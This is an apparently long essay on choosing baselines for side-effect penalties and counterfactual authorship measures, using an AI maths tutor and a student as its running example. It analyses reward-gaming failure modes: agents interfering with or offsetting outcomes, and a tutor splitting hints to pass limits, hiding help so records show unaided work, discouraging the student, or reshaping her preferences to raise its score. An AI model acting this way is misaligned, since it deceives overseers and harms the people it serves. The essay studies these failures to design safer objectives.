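A baseline with an idle agent can differ from one with no agent, because the agent's mere presence can influence what happens. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that an early proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein used a baseline in which nobody had ever deployed the agent. Later work used one in which the agent is present but does nothing. The effect of the agent's presence is why the student has a 0.2 chance in one row of the table and 0.1 in another.

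### The sushi belt and the vase

The three baselines led to different behaviour in gridworlds, which are small simulated rooms divided into squares, in which an agent learns by trial and error. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish.

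Once the person has eaten the sushi, nothing can restore it, so the world has moved irreversibly away from its starting state. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with a starting-state baseline took the dish off the belt to prevent this, a failure they call interference. It happened with two of their three measures of change, one based on which states the agent can still reach and the other on which goals it can still achieve. On a scale from 0 for the undesired behaviour to 1 for the desired one, these agents scored 0. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, so adding the penalty made the behaviour worse. Agents with either inaction baseline left the dish alone. Turner and colleagues saw interference in a different gridworld, where an agent with a starting-state baseline stopped a moving pallet from reaching a person.

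The student's own progress corresponds to the meal. If the baseline is the student as she was on Monday, a lemma she finds on her own on Wednesday counts as a departure from it. An assistant penalized for every departure would have a reason to stop her from learning anything. A reward for gains over the same baseline has a different fault, because it rewards the assistant for what she learned in Tuesday's lecture. A frozen baseline avoids both problems only if the assistant is the only source of change, as it can be with a simulated student.

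In the second test, a vase on the belt will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. In the inaction baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. With most of the penalties that Krakovna and colleagues tried, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the points and then put it back to be broken. They call this offsetting. Some versions that penalised only irreversible losses avoided it, because removing the vase can be undone and so incurred no penalty.

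An authorship objective could fail in the same way. Suppose the assistant is rewarded when the student completes the proof, then penalized for each day that a proof exists that she would not have found alone. Its best plan is to help her finish and then persuade her that the proof is wrong. A floor constraint creates no such incentive, because it does not penalize leaving her better off than the baseline.

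The stepwise baseline passed both tests. It penalizes the agent for each action only once, when the action also earns its reward, so the agent gains nothing by undoing the action later. Of seven agents tested in five gridworlds designed by Turner and other researchers, only the one that combined this baseline with a forecast of delayed effects behaved well in all five.

### Objections to "stopping now"

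Later work has weakened the case for the stepwise baseline. Krakovna and colleagues themselves raised one problem. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing would cause a crash. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling it. Similarly, an assistant may have led the student halfway through a method she doesn't know. Stopping there would leave her stuck, so almost any further help compares well with stopping, including giving her the complete proof.

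Another problem concerns delayed effects. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues describe an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent incurs the penalty for this predicted effect when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the baseline of doing nothing already includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door. An agent compared with a world in which it had never acted would close it.

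Good tutors try to undo the reliance that their help creates. They may give a student a lemma to get her started, then ask her the next day to prove it herself. An assistant that uses a stepwise baseline has no reason to ask, because by then the baseline already includes her reliance on the lemma.

The same paper recommends measuring from the beginning, and it confirms that a baseline is needed. Agents rewarded for keeping future tasks possible took the sushi in every episode when they had no baseline, and never took it when they had a do-nothing baseline. A version that used a neural network to estimate the reward interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it.

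But measuring from the beginning brings offsetting back. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) proposed rewarding the agent only while the task remains done, so that undoing the task would lose it more reward than it would avoid in penalties. The assistant, for example, might be rewarded only while the student can still explain her proof. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other damage. They add that many tasks have no clear point of completion, which is true of learning mathematics, and that an agent with continuing rewards has a reason to avoid being switched off. They conclude that the field needs a new baseline that lets an agent undo the means it used without undoing the result.

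Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, see some merit in a compromise that compares a short period of action with an equally short period of inaction. An agent that went through a door would then close it behind itself, but it would leave old changes alone. They argue that reversing old changes can do serious harm because people may have made decisions that rely on them. For example, a student who chose her second-year courses based on what she learned with an assistant would be badly served if the assistant tried to return her to the path she would have taken without it.

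Recent papers still use different baselines. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline for the original reasons that it penalizes each action only once and does not penalize inaction. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) instead uses the world in which nobody deploys the agent, and takes the value of that world as the line between beneficial and detrimental performance.

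### A proof in five steps

The stepwise approach has a further weakness when help comes in small pieces. Suppose a proof has five independent steps and the student has a 50% chance of finding each one. Her chance of completing the proof alone is (1/2)⁵, or 1/32. The assistant gives her four hints, each settling one step.

| Hints given | Chance of finishing alone from there | Rise from the latest hint |
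|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/32 | |
| 1 | 1/16 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 0.25 |

A designer who wants to prevent handover might forbid any hint that raises her chance by more than 0.3. All four hints pass, although together they raise it by 0.47. The limit blocks a fifth hint, which would add 0.5, but the assistant can split that hint into two that pass. The first raises her chance from 0.5 to 0.71, and the second raises it from 0.71 to 1. The six permitted hints together give her the whole proof.

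The penalty also depends on when the baseline is set. If it is set just before the last step, the student has an even chance of finishing alone, so with λ = 1 the authorship penalty for supplying that step would be 0.5. A baseline set before the first hint makes the penalty 0.97. The later baseline also gives 0.5 for a student who worked out the first four steps herself, so it doesn't distinguish her from one who was given them.

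Adding up the rises fixes part of this. With a limit of 0.3 on the total, the assistant could give three hints (0.22) but not four. However, this rule allows the most help to students who have done the least, since a single hint on the last step would exceed the limit for the student who had done the other four herself.

A better rule would limit the factor by which hints multiply her chance. Each hint here doubles it, whenever it comes, and splitting a hint into parts doesn't change the product. A limit of four would allow either student two hints. The measure also reflects how hard each step was for her, since a hint on a step that she had only a 10% chance of finding would multiply her chance by ten. The designer is then counting the steps the assistant supplied and weighting them by difficulty, which is close to measuring contribution directly.

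### Leaving every decision to the person

The delegation baseline, in which the assistant is present but passes every decision to the person, is part of a proposal by the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy. Kosoy's Hippocratic principle is that an AI shouldn't make things worse than letting the user handle them alone, in expectation and by the user's own beliefs. The user and the AI share one set of controls, such as a keyboard, and the AI decides at each moment whether to act or to hand control to the user. In simplified form, the condition is

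E[(V_user − V_AI)₊] ≤ ε

V_user is the expected value of the outcome, from the user's point of view, if the user makes every decision. V_AI is the same quantity when the AI follows its own plan, and ε is a small number. The plus sign means a negative difference counts as zero. The outer E averages over the AI's uncertainty about the user and the world, and the condition must hold no matter when the outcome is measured.

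The plus sign makes this stricter than a floor on the average. Suppose the assistant can't tell which of two equally likely kinds of student it is dealing with. Hints would raise the first kind's chance from 0.2 to 0.8 and lower the second kind's from 0.6 to 0.4, because they disrupt that student's own approach. The average chance rises from 0.4 to 0.6, so the condition q ≥ p holds. But the Hippocratic condition excludes the first kind's gain and counts the second kind's loss of 0.2, weighted by its probability of one half, which gives 0.1. This exceeds an ε of 0.01, so the assistant may not give the hints until it knows more.

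An AI that always delegates satisfies the condition trivially. Delegation is also a better baseline than inaction in the winding road example, because the AI hands the wheel to a driver instead of letting go of it. But the driver must be ready to take over, and a person who has come to depend on the AI may not be.

Kosoy sketched a method, later revised, to show that an AI can do better than always delegating. The AI samples actions the user might have taken and picks one from the best fraction of them. This limits the danger, because if the user would make some disastrous move 1% of the time, an AI that picks from the best fifth makes it at most 5% of the time. The AI does this over short periods and checks after each one how the user rates her prospects. Kosoy expects such an AI to play chess substantially better than its user, by repeatedly reaching positions that the user recognises as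 good but would have needed luck to reach herself.

The method does little to preserve authorship, as the five-step proof shows. If the assistant samples five of the student's possible attempts at each step and can recognise a correct one, it succeeds at each step with probability 31/32 and at the whole proof with probability 0.85. The student might have written any one of these lines herself, but her chance of writing all five was only 1/32.

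A floor constraint also protects a person better when it applies to individual cases and not just to averages. *Counterfactual harm* gives the example of Alice, who invests $80 and expects a return that averages $100 with a standard deviation of $100. If her AI assistant multiplied the investment by 20, her average return would be $2,000, but about one time in six she would lose 20 times what she would otherwise have lost. This would satisfy a floor on her average return but violate a floor on each outcome. The decision support systems of Straitouri and colleagues let the designer limit how often such individual losses occur.

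The assistant could also make a trade, unknown to Alice, that adds $10 to whatever she would have made. This trade passes both kinds of floor, although she had no part in it. Kosoy's condition could rule it out if Alice values making her own investments, because V measures value from the user's point of view. The protection would then come from what the designer puts into V, not from the baseline.

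### Who decides what "without" means

So choosing a baseline is arguably a value judgement. The causal facts don't settle it, as two cases in *Counterfactual harm* illustrate. In the first, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In the second, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't stop her, shoots him so that he dies without pain. Both cases have the same causal structure, but intuitively Alice harms Bob only in the first. To match these intuitions, the paper ignores Alice's effect on Eve in the theft case and includes it in the shooting case.

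The designer faces the same choice with the student who has a second assistant on her phone. The laptop's assistant makes a difference only if the baseline assumes the phone stays silent, as it actually did. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) likewise treats the default as an input that depends on context, and finds that whether an event counts as harm depends heavily on that default.

In Krakovna's view, a baseline describes what happens by default, whether or not that is desirable, and serves to filter out effects that the agent didn't cause. She was replying to a commenter on her post who had suggested that a baseline sometimes describes what should happen and sometimes what shouldn't. Lindner and colleagues instead want the baseline to be a safe course of action. Krakovna's position works well for a conveyor belt, which moves the same way whatever anyone thinks of it. It is harder to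 apply to the student, because whether she looks up proofs "by default" depends partly on whether her university allows it.

The best reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that the purpose of a comparison can determine the baseline. *Counterfactual harm* compares questions about harm to the question of whether a treatment is effective, which can't be answered without knowing the alternative. A doctor who fails to give the treatment that clinical guidelines require has harmed the patient, because the natural comparison is with that treatment. A bystander who also does nothing hasn't, because nobody expected the bystander to treat anyone. Both do nothing, with the same result, and the question being asked determines the baseline for each.

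For teaching, the relevant comparison is with what the student could do later if she had taken the same course without the assistant. For fair credit, it is with what she could do using only the help the rules allow everyone else. If other students may use a search engine, her baseline is 0.95 and the assistant has given her no advantage. For safety, the comparison is with a world in which nobody deployed the system, as in Marklund and colleagues' definition of catastrophe. A robot that knocks over a vase also makes the outcome worse than this baseline, so they add a second reference point, the value of a world whose course is unrelated to human preferences. They define a catastrophe as a large fall towards that value.

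This reply is convincing when there is one purpose that everyone knows, but the student's assistant has several. Her lecturer wants her to learn, the examiner wants fair marks, and she wants a proof by Friday. Over the week, the assistant's help raises her chance by 0.7 compared with a world where it was never switched on, and lowers it slightly compared with one where she used a search engine. Someone has to choose which figure enters the objective, and at present it is usually the company that trains the assistant.

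## What can be known about what one person would have done

Suppose the student's lecturer, her examiner and the company that trains the assistant agree that the baseline is a week in which nobody switched the assistant on. She used the assistant and handed in a proof on Friday. To judge that proof, they need to know whether she would have found one without the assistant.

### The most similar world

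Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the most popular philosophical account of counterfactuals in the late 1960s and early 1970s. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. "Without the assistant, she would have found the proof" is true if she finds it in all the worlds where the assistant is off and as little else as possible differs from the actual world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of judging whether a glass that nobody dropped would have broken if dropped. We consider worlds where little but the drop has changed, and ignore those where bubble wrap suddenly appears around the glass.

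According to Kment, when the change happens at a particular time, the closest worlds share our history until shortly before the change and obey our laws of nature afterwards. In those worlds, the student has the same talent, textbook and lecture notes on Monday evening, and she works alone from then on.

But similarity is vague, and the topic of conversation often determines which similarities matter. The encyclopedia gives the philosopher W. V. Quine's example of Julius Caesar commanding an army in the Korean War. He would have used the atom bomb if the conversation is about his brutality, or catapults if it is about his choice of weapons. Extra details can also reverse an answer. An Olympic athlete would have won the race, but not with a broken leg, unless the other runners were snails. Hájek, in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, finds structural problems with both "the most" and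 "similar". Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, say that Lewis's approach "only shifts, not solves" the problem.

Dawid and Musio argue that people have to choose which facts the actual and counterfactual worlds share, and that no choice is right in every context. Their example is the lawsuits in which American states sued to recover health costs from tobacco companies that had hidden the dangers of smoking. If the companies had been honest, many smokers would have quit and lived longer, and their extra years might have cost the health services more than smoking did. The lawsuits seem to require a comparison with a world in which people were healthier but died at the same age, although honesty would have changed when they died.

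The student's working hours raise the same problem. Suppose each hour of work alone gives her a 5% chance of finding the key idea. She worked for two hours before she asked the assistant, which gave her about a 10% chance. If she had kept going for 20 hours because she had nobody to ask, her chance would have been 64%. If she was determined enough to work for 40 hours, it would have been 87%. We can hold her hours fixed to estimate what she could do with the effort she made, or let them vary to estimate what she would have done if she had needed to make more. With no deadline and unlimited patience, she would almost certainly have found the idea eventually, just as a person whose death is the subject of a lawsuit would have died eventually anyway.

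### When the outcome turns on chance

Even with the hours fixed, we have only a probability that she would have found the proof. If the idea depended on her happening to reread a certain page of her notes after lunch on Wednesday, she finds the proof in some of the closest possible worlds but not in others. For Lewis, "she would have found it" and "she would not have found it" are then both false, because each would have to hold in all the closest worlds to be true. Stalnaker holds that only one world is closest. If nothing determines which one it is, "she would have found it" is neither true nor false.

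Kment points out that if nearly everything depends on chance, we can rarely say that an event would not have happened, only that its chance would have been different. Hájek defends the title claim of *Most Counterfactuals are False* on similar grounds. He thinks that if there is any chance she would not have found the proof, it is false that she would have. Mellor (2018) replies in *Chances and Conditionals* that chances don't make counterfactuals false, because chances are compatible with hidden details that settle the outcome. In *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, Stefánsson (2017) proposes "counterfacts", which are basic facts about what would have happened. Hájek rejects this proposal in *contra counterfactism*. Stefánsson describes counterfacts as unobservable, so an assistant couldn't consult them even if he is right.

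Claims about the probability that someone would have done something are easier to defend than yes-or-no claims. If nobody flips a fair coin, it seems natural to say that it would have had a 50% chance of landing heads, even if there is no fact about which side would have come up. So an objective that uses p as a probability can make sense without a definite answer for each student, but one that counts the students who "would have done it anyway" needs those answers.

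### How courts settle the question

Courts have to reach a verdict whether or not there is a fact about what would have happened. *If* (Strassfeld, 1992) describes American judges as swinging between bravado and dread over counterfactual questions. In 1920, for example, a federal court dismissed as "pure conjecture" the claim that life buoys would have saved a man who drowned after falling from a barge. Strassfeld quotes the legal scholar John Leubsdorf, who thought it reasonable to conclude that a building would still be standing if the defendant's explosives hadn't gone off, but compared working out the exact racial make-up a school would have had without constitutional violations to "writing a treatise on the habits of unicorns."

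According to Strassfeld, courts often avoid deciding what a person would have done. They may ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, leave the matter to a jury, or refuse a remedy as too speculative. They may also assign the burden of proof to one side. For example, an employer accused of firing a bus driver for recruiting union members said it would have fired him anyway for leaving his keys in the bus and taking unauthorised breaks. In 1983 the US Supreme Court allowed the labour board to make the employer prove this. When courts do try to decide what a person would have done, they may rely on the person's habits or on presumptions about how a class of people behaves.

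A university could adopt the same conventions. It could look at how many earlier exercises the student solved alone, or presume that she would have done as well as others with her marks. It would also need a rule for doubtful cases, and its choice of rule would determine the outcome, since the evidence is the same under any rule. The assistant will refuse in all of these cases if it may help only with proof that she would fail alone, and will help in all of them if it may refuse only with proof that she would succeed.

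### From 37.5 to 62.5 per cent

A presumption about students like her should be based on data, ideally from a randomised trial. Suppose a university randomly chooses which students get help with the exercise, and 80% of those with help succeed, compared with 50% of those without. We want to know how likely it is that a student who succeeded with help would have failed alone.

Statisticians describe each student by two *potential outcomes*, her result with help and her result without it, of which only one ever becomes visible. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the *probability of necessity*, or PN, as

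PN = P(she would have failed without help | she had help and succeeded)

Of every 100 students, 80 would succeed with help and 50 would succeed alone. So at most 50 of the 80 could have managed without help, and at least 30 needed it, which makes PN at least 30/80, or 37.5%. Everyone who needed help would fail alone, and only 50 students would fail alone. So at most 50 of the 80 needed help, which makes PN at most 50/80, or 62.5%.

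Both limits are possible, as these two imaginary groups of 100 students show.

| Type of student | Help hurts nobody | Help hurts 20 students |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with or without help | 50 | 30 |
| Succeeds only with help | 30 | 50 |
| Succeeds only without help | 0 | 20 |
| Fails either way | 20 | 0 |
| **Probability of necessity** | **37.5%** | **62.5%** |

In both groups, 80 students succeed with help and 50 without it, so the trial can't distinguish them. A trial with a million students would measure the 80% and 50% more precisely, but it would leave the same range. If q is the success rate with help and p the rate without it, the general result is

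max(0, q − p)/q ≤ PN ≤ min(q, 1 − p)/q

Tian and Pearl proved that these limits are sharp, which means that nobody can narrow them without further data or assumptions. American courts have often held a product responsible for an illness if exposure more than doubled the risk. The formula supports this rule, because PN must exceed 50% when q is more than twice p. But Dawid and Musio warn that a smaller increase doesn't show that PN is below 50%. In this trial, help multiplies the success rate by only 1.6, yet PN could be as high as 62.5%.

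The authorship penalty uses 1 − p, which is 50% here. This equals PN if success with help is unrelated to whether a student would have succeeded alone. That is unlikely, because an able student has a better chance with or without help. The two figures are also equal if help guarantees success, as a complete handover does. In that case we know that half of the successful students would have failed alone, but not which half.

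### Assumptions and data that narrow the range

If help never turns a success into a failure, the probability of necessity (PN) is exactly 37.5%. Tian and Pearl call this assumption *monotonicity*. It can fail if the student trusts a mistake the assistant makes, or if a hint leads her away from an approach that would have worked.

The trial alone can't test this assumption, but the choices of similar students sometimes can. If help never hurts, everyone who would succeed alone would also succeed with help. Students who choose for themselves whether to use the assistant should therefore succeed at a rate between 50% and 80%. A rate of 90% would show that some students do better alone and turned down the help, while 70% would be compatible with the assumption but wouldn't prove it.

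Data on people's choices can also narrow the range for PN itself. Tian and Pearl analyse an invented lawsuit in which 16 of every 1,000 patients in a trial die with a drug and 14 die without it. The trial alone is compatible with any PN from 12.5% to 100%. Outside the trial, half of the patients choose the drug. Two of every 1,000 who take it die, compared with 28 of every 1,000 who avoid it. Since those who avoid it are half of all patients, their deaths amount to 14 per 1,000 patients overall, which is the trial's entire death rate without the drug. So none of the patients who chose the drug would have died without it, and PN is 100%.

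Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, doubt that such combinations often work in practice, because the people in the trial must be similar to those in ordinary use. They mention an arthritis study with two nearly identical parts, where patients taking the same drug had different outcomes in each part. Students who volunteer for a trial may differ just as much from those who open an assistant the night before a deadline.

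A test before the trial may help more. Suppose it divides the students into two equal groups, strong and weak. Strong students succeed 90% of the time alone and 95% with help, while weak students succeed 10% of the time alone and 65% with help. The overall rates are still 50% and 80%, but the range for PN narrows to between 37.5% and 46.9%. Among weak students who succeeded with help, it is between 85% and 100%. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) gets narrower ranges by adding partial knowledge of which variables affect which. But these ranges still describe students who resemble her in the ways that someone has measured.

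Testing the same student both ways doesn't solve the problem either. Dawid and Senn describe drug studies in which each volunteer takes two versions of a medicine on separate days. But a student can't forget a proof she has read, and a new exercise would test her on different mathematics, at a time when she knows more. Even in one of the drug studies, the average over all volunteers was a better guide than an estimate from each person's own results.

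### The average world and the one that would have occurred

Suppose a person walks into a room where a robot is standing and, one time in ten, knocks over a vase. Krakovna and colleagues want the robot to leave the person alone on that occasion and to avoid breaking the vase on the other nine. A penalty for departing from the average outcome gives the robot a reason to stop the person, because the vase usually survives and a broken vase is therefore far from the average. Krakovna and colleagues would therefore like to compare the robot's behaviour with what would have happened on each specific occasion.

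They suggest fixing a simulation's random seed, the number that determines all its chance events, so that the designer can run the same occasion with and without the robot. They add that it is unclear how anyone could do this outside a simulation.

Suppose 100 students each have a probability p = 0.5 of finding the proof without help, and the assistant gives it to all of them. Compared with the average, the gain is 0.5 for each student. Compared with what each student would have done, it is 0 for about 50 of them and 1 for the rest. The totals are about the same, so a gain reward summed over many students can use the average. A permission rule has to separate the students who need help from those who don't, which requires knowing what each of them would have done.

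Simulated students only partly avoid the problem. Repeated attempts, such as those in Macina and colleagues' study, measure only an average. A designer could rerun one attempt with the same random seed and add a hint. But the hint changes the probabilities of the words that follow, so the same random numbers may select different words. Two programs that choose words with the same probabilities can also use the random numbers differently, and so give different predictions of what this student would have written without the hint.

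### Decisions and credit

The statistician Philip Dawid has long argued that decisions don't require individual counterfactuals. In an example he gives with Senn, 49% of patients recover with a treatment and 21% recover without it. A doctor who knows nothing else relevant about a patient should offer the treatment. Even afterwards, no one knows what would have happened to that patient under the other choice, and Dawid and Senn think it should play no part in the decision.

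They also show how using it can do damage. In one of their examples, 49% of patients recover only if treated and 21% recover only if untreated. If the doctor weights each harm three times as heavily as each benefit, the harms outweigh the benefits by 63 to 49. Withholding treatment then lowers the recovery rate from 49% to 21%. With the same weights, the assistant should help the students if help hurts nobody, but not if it benefits 50 and hurts 20, because 3 × 20 = 60. The trial can't show which is the case, and refusing help means 30 fewer successes per 100 students either way.

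Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, point out that when the outcome is death, more people will generally die under the counterfactual rule. Defenders of the rule can reply that an average leaves out the complaint of someone the treatment kills. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) is a recent contribution to this continuing dispute. For an assistant whose only aim is for as many students as possible to succeed, Dawid and Senn are right that the two success rates are enough.

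Assigning credit for an outcome is different from deciding what to do. Dawid and Musio use the example of Juanita, who is considering a cholesterol drug that may cause diabetes. To decide, she needs two forecasts of her risk, one with the drug and one without it. If she has already taken the drug and developed diabetes, forecasts can't tell her whether the drug caused it. Dawid and Musio conclude that this question requires a counterfactual. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid says that such questions involve "too many ambiguities" for the usual causal models. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), which defends a mathematical theory of counterfactuals, concedes that nobody can check counterfactuals against the real world without making assumptions.

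An objective that protects authorship combines both problems, because the assistant has to decide whether to help, and the value of helping depends on who will deserve credit for the proof. Dawid's solution for decisions isn't enough if credit depends on what the student would have done alone, but the assistant doesn't need that counterfactual if credit depends on what she contributed.

People assign blame for individual cases even when a machine does better on average. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) discusses the self-driving taxis of General Motors' Cruise division. A 2023 report found that these taxis had 94% fewer at-fault accidents than comparable taxis with human drivers. About a week later, a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian for about 20 feet, a mistake that Lehner and Yeo say a human driver would not have made. California withdrew the company's licence.

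They also work through an invented example about cancer screening. When doctors use AI, better diagnoses raise the expected value of the outcomes from 0.18 to 0.40. But the value to the clinic falls to 0.15 once credit and blame are included. One reason is that reviewers identify 80% of the cancers missed because of the AI but only 1% of those caught because of it. Hindsight can make this worse, because experts who already know the answer may wrongly believe they would have reached it without AI.

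### Withholding help at random

An assistant could measure the baseline by refusing one in ten requests at random and recording how those students do. This would give the current unaided success rate of students who ask for help, and the designer could keep it up to date, unlike a frozen baseline. Comparing it with the success rate of the students who got help would give the average gain. The comparison wouldn't show what any particular helped student would have done alone, so PN could still be anywhere between 37.5% and 62.5%.

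If the assistant instead decides at random who has access to it, some students with access won't use it. Suppose 74% of students with access succeed, compared with 50% of those without, and that 80% of those with access use it. If access makes no difference to students who don't use it, the whole difference of 24 percentage points comes from the 80% who do. Their average gain is therefore 24/0.8, or 30 points. Dawid and Musio, who discuss this kind of trial, note that we can't tell which of the students without access would have used it. The calculation also fails if access alone changes behaviour, for example by leading students to start later.

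Measuring how often students succeed without help harms some of those whom the assistant turns away. To estimate a success rate near 50% to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the assistant must refuse about 385 requests. If help would have raised the success rate by 30 points, about 115 of those students will fail because they were refused. Measuring one student's rate to within 10 points would take nearly 100 refusals on exercises of equal difficulty, and her rate would change as she improved. Some people will also decline to take part if it means working without AI.

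A gentler version is to suggest to randomly chosen students that they try alone for an hour first. Nobody loses access, but the experiment measures the effect only on students who try alone because of the suggestion, and only if the suggestion doesn't put anyone off trying alone.

Random refusal also gives the wrong baseline when students help one another. Suppose 40% of the students whom the assistant turns away get its proof from a friend, and the rest succeed half the time. The students turned away then have an overall success rate of 70%, so the assistant's gain appears to be 10 percentage points when it is 30. The gain can also look too large if study groups have broken up because most students now use the assistant. A student whom it turns away then has neither the assistant nor a group, so her chance of success may be lower than if nobody had the assistant.

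A university can reduce these errors by giving the assistant to some whole classes and not to others, so that friends are usually in the same group. But students in the same class tend to succeed or fail together, so 40 classes of 30 students can provide much less information than 1,200 students assigned individually. Students may also share proofs between classes.

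## How an assistant changes the baseline it is judged by

An assistant affects how often students succeed without it. Students who learn from it can do more alone, but those who let it do their exercises may soon do less. If the objective uses the latest estimate of the unaided success rate instead of a frozen baseline, the assistant can score higher by making students worse at working alone.

### Two terms with the same student

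Suppose a student works with the assistant for two terms. Alone, she would solve 60% of her exercises in the first term. With the assistant, she solves 90% in both terms. If the assistant spends the first term teaching her, her unaided success rate rises to 80% by the second term. If it gives her answers instead, the rate falls to 40%.

A gain reward is q − p each term. If the designer measures p again before the second term, the assistant receives (0.9 − 0.6) + (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.4 for teaching and (0.9 − 0.6) + (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.8 for giving answers. It receives twice as much for harming her, because she then needs it more. Dividing each gain by the room for improvement, as Macina and colleagues do, changes the totals to 1.25 for teaching and 1.58 for giving answers, so the assistant still receives more for giving answers.

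| Objective | After teaching | After giving answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gain reward over both terms, baseline measured each term | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Gain reward over both terms, frozen baseline | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Reward for unaided success in the second term | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Permission rule in the second term, t = 0.5 | withhold help | help |
| Authorship penalty: score for helping in the second term, v = 0.5, λ = 1 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
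| Floor constraint: lowest acceptable success rate in the second term | 0.8 | 0.4 |

With a frozen baseline, which some researchers use when they train tutors on simulated students, the assistant scores 0.6 whether or not it gives answers. The damage from giving answers doesn't affect the score, so a small advantage elsewhere can determine which option scores higher. If giving answers raised the first term's success rate from 0.9 to 1, the assistant would score 0.7 by giving answers, so it would do better to give them.

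A reward for her unaided success in the second term favours teaching, even if it slows her down at first. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) analyses the same trade-off for a firm. Keeping a worker involved in tasks that AI could do lowers current output if the worker is less skilled than the AI, but it builds skill for later. As the AI becomes more reliable, the firm must keep its workers more involved, because they get less practice from the AI's failures.

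The permission rule forbids help in the first term, since 0.6 is above the threshold. If the assistant obeys, it can't lower her rate by giving answers. But her rate might fall for other reasons, such as remarks that put her off or answers from another company's assistant. Once her rate reaches 0.4, the rule allows the help it was meant to prevent. An assistant that is also rewarded for each exercise it helps with would benefit from her decline.

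The floor constraint weakens in a similar way. After a term of giving her answers, the assistant could let her success rate drop to 0.4 without violating the constraint. The authorship penalty, by contrast, shrinks as her unaided rate rises, which gives the assistant a reason to teach her but also a reason to make that rate look higher than it is.

### Other ways to move the baseline

The unaided rate depends on more than skill. It also depends on which exercise she attempts, how long she persists and what the designer counts as help, so an assistant can influence it in several other ways:

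- Steering her towards goals she would have reached anyway. Since the authorship penalty is small for exercises she would probably solve alone, the assistant can keep its score high by recommending those. A gain reward favours exercises that are far too hard for her.
- Discouraging her. If the assistant tells her that hardly anyone solves an exercise alone, she may give up after an hour. Her skill is the same, but her unaided rate falls and the gain reward rises.
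- Hiding help. The assistant could work the key idea into a chat about something else the day before she starts. The records would then show that she solved the exercise alone. It could also defeat a reward for later unaided performance by giving away the test questions.
- Changing what she wants. If the assistant persuades her that finding proofs is clerical work, she may no longer mind when it finds them for her. Kosoy's condition measures value from the user's point of view, so it would then offer her authorship no protection.

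A designer needs to distinguish incentives from side effects. The assistant has an incentive to lower the user's unaided rate if doing so raises its score. If the rate falls without raising the score, the drop is a side effect. In the two-term example, remeasuring the baseline creates an incentive. Freezing the baseline removes that incentive, but the user's unaided rate is still only 0.4 after a term of being given answers.

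*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) offers a general method for removing such incentives. The designer marks part of the world as "delicate", for example a person's preferences, and trains the agent only on the effects of its actions that reach the reward without passing through that part. If the student's unaided rate is the delicate part, her assistant earns reward as though the rate had stayed at 0.6, which here gives the same result as a frozen baseline. The paper distinguishes an agent with no intention of affecting the delicate part from one that tries to keep it unchanged. The student also needs the second kind of protection, because she can no longer do the exercises, whether or not the assistant was rewarded for that loss.

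Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, think such side effects are likely. They argue that an AI system that tries to satisfy people's intentions will tend to change those intentions, because reducing people's control over their lives eventually becomes the simplest solution. In their simulations, an AI system could change people's goals drastically even when its influence was 10 to 100 times weaker than other influences. The simulations use simple models of people, so they show only that this can happen. The paper proposes evaluating people's agency separately from the system's other goals, penalising any loss of agency, and setting fixed limits on the system's influence over values.

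### A model of skill and delegation

Damage can also build up when the assistant has no objective of its own. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a learner who faces many similar tasks and gets feedback on all of them. Her skill θ runs from 0 to 1 and determines how well she works alone. In this model, p is the share of tasks she delegates to the AI and not her unaided success rate, which corresponds more closely to θ. Skill and delegation change together:

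dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) · [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p) · [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

The left-hand sides are the speeds at which skill and delegation change. θₐ is the AI's skill, Δ is the rate at which unused skill decays, and κ is how fast the learner adjusts her reliance on the AI.

In the first equation, (1 − p)(1 − θ) represents practice. She improves through the tasks she does herself, and faster when she has more to learn. The term Δpθ represents forgetting, which increases with the share of tasks she delegates and the skill she has to lose. The second equation compares her average error when she works alone, (1 − θ)², with the AI's, (1 − θₐ)². She delegates more when the AI's error is smaller and less when hers is smaller. The factors in front of the square brackets keep p and θ between 0 and 1.

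If she always delegates the same share of tasks, her skill settles where practice balances forgetting:

θ = (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp)

With p = 0.3 and Δ = 2, this gives 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54, for any starting skill between 0 and 1. If she never delegates, her skill rises to 1.

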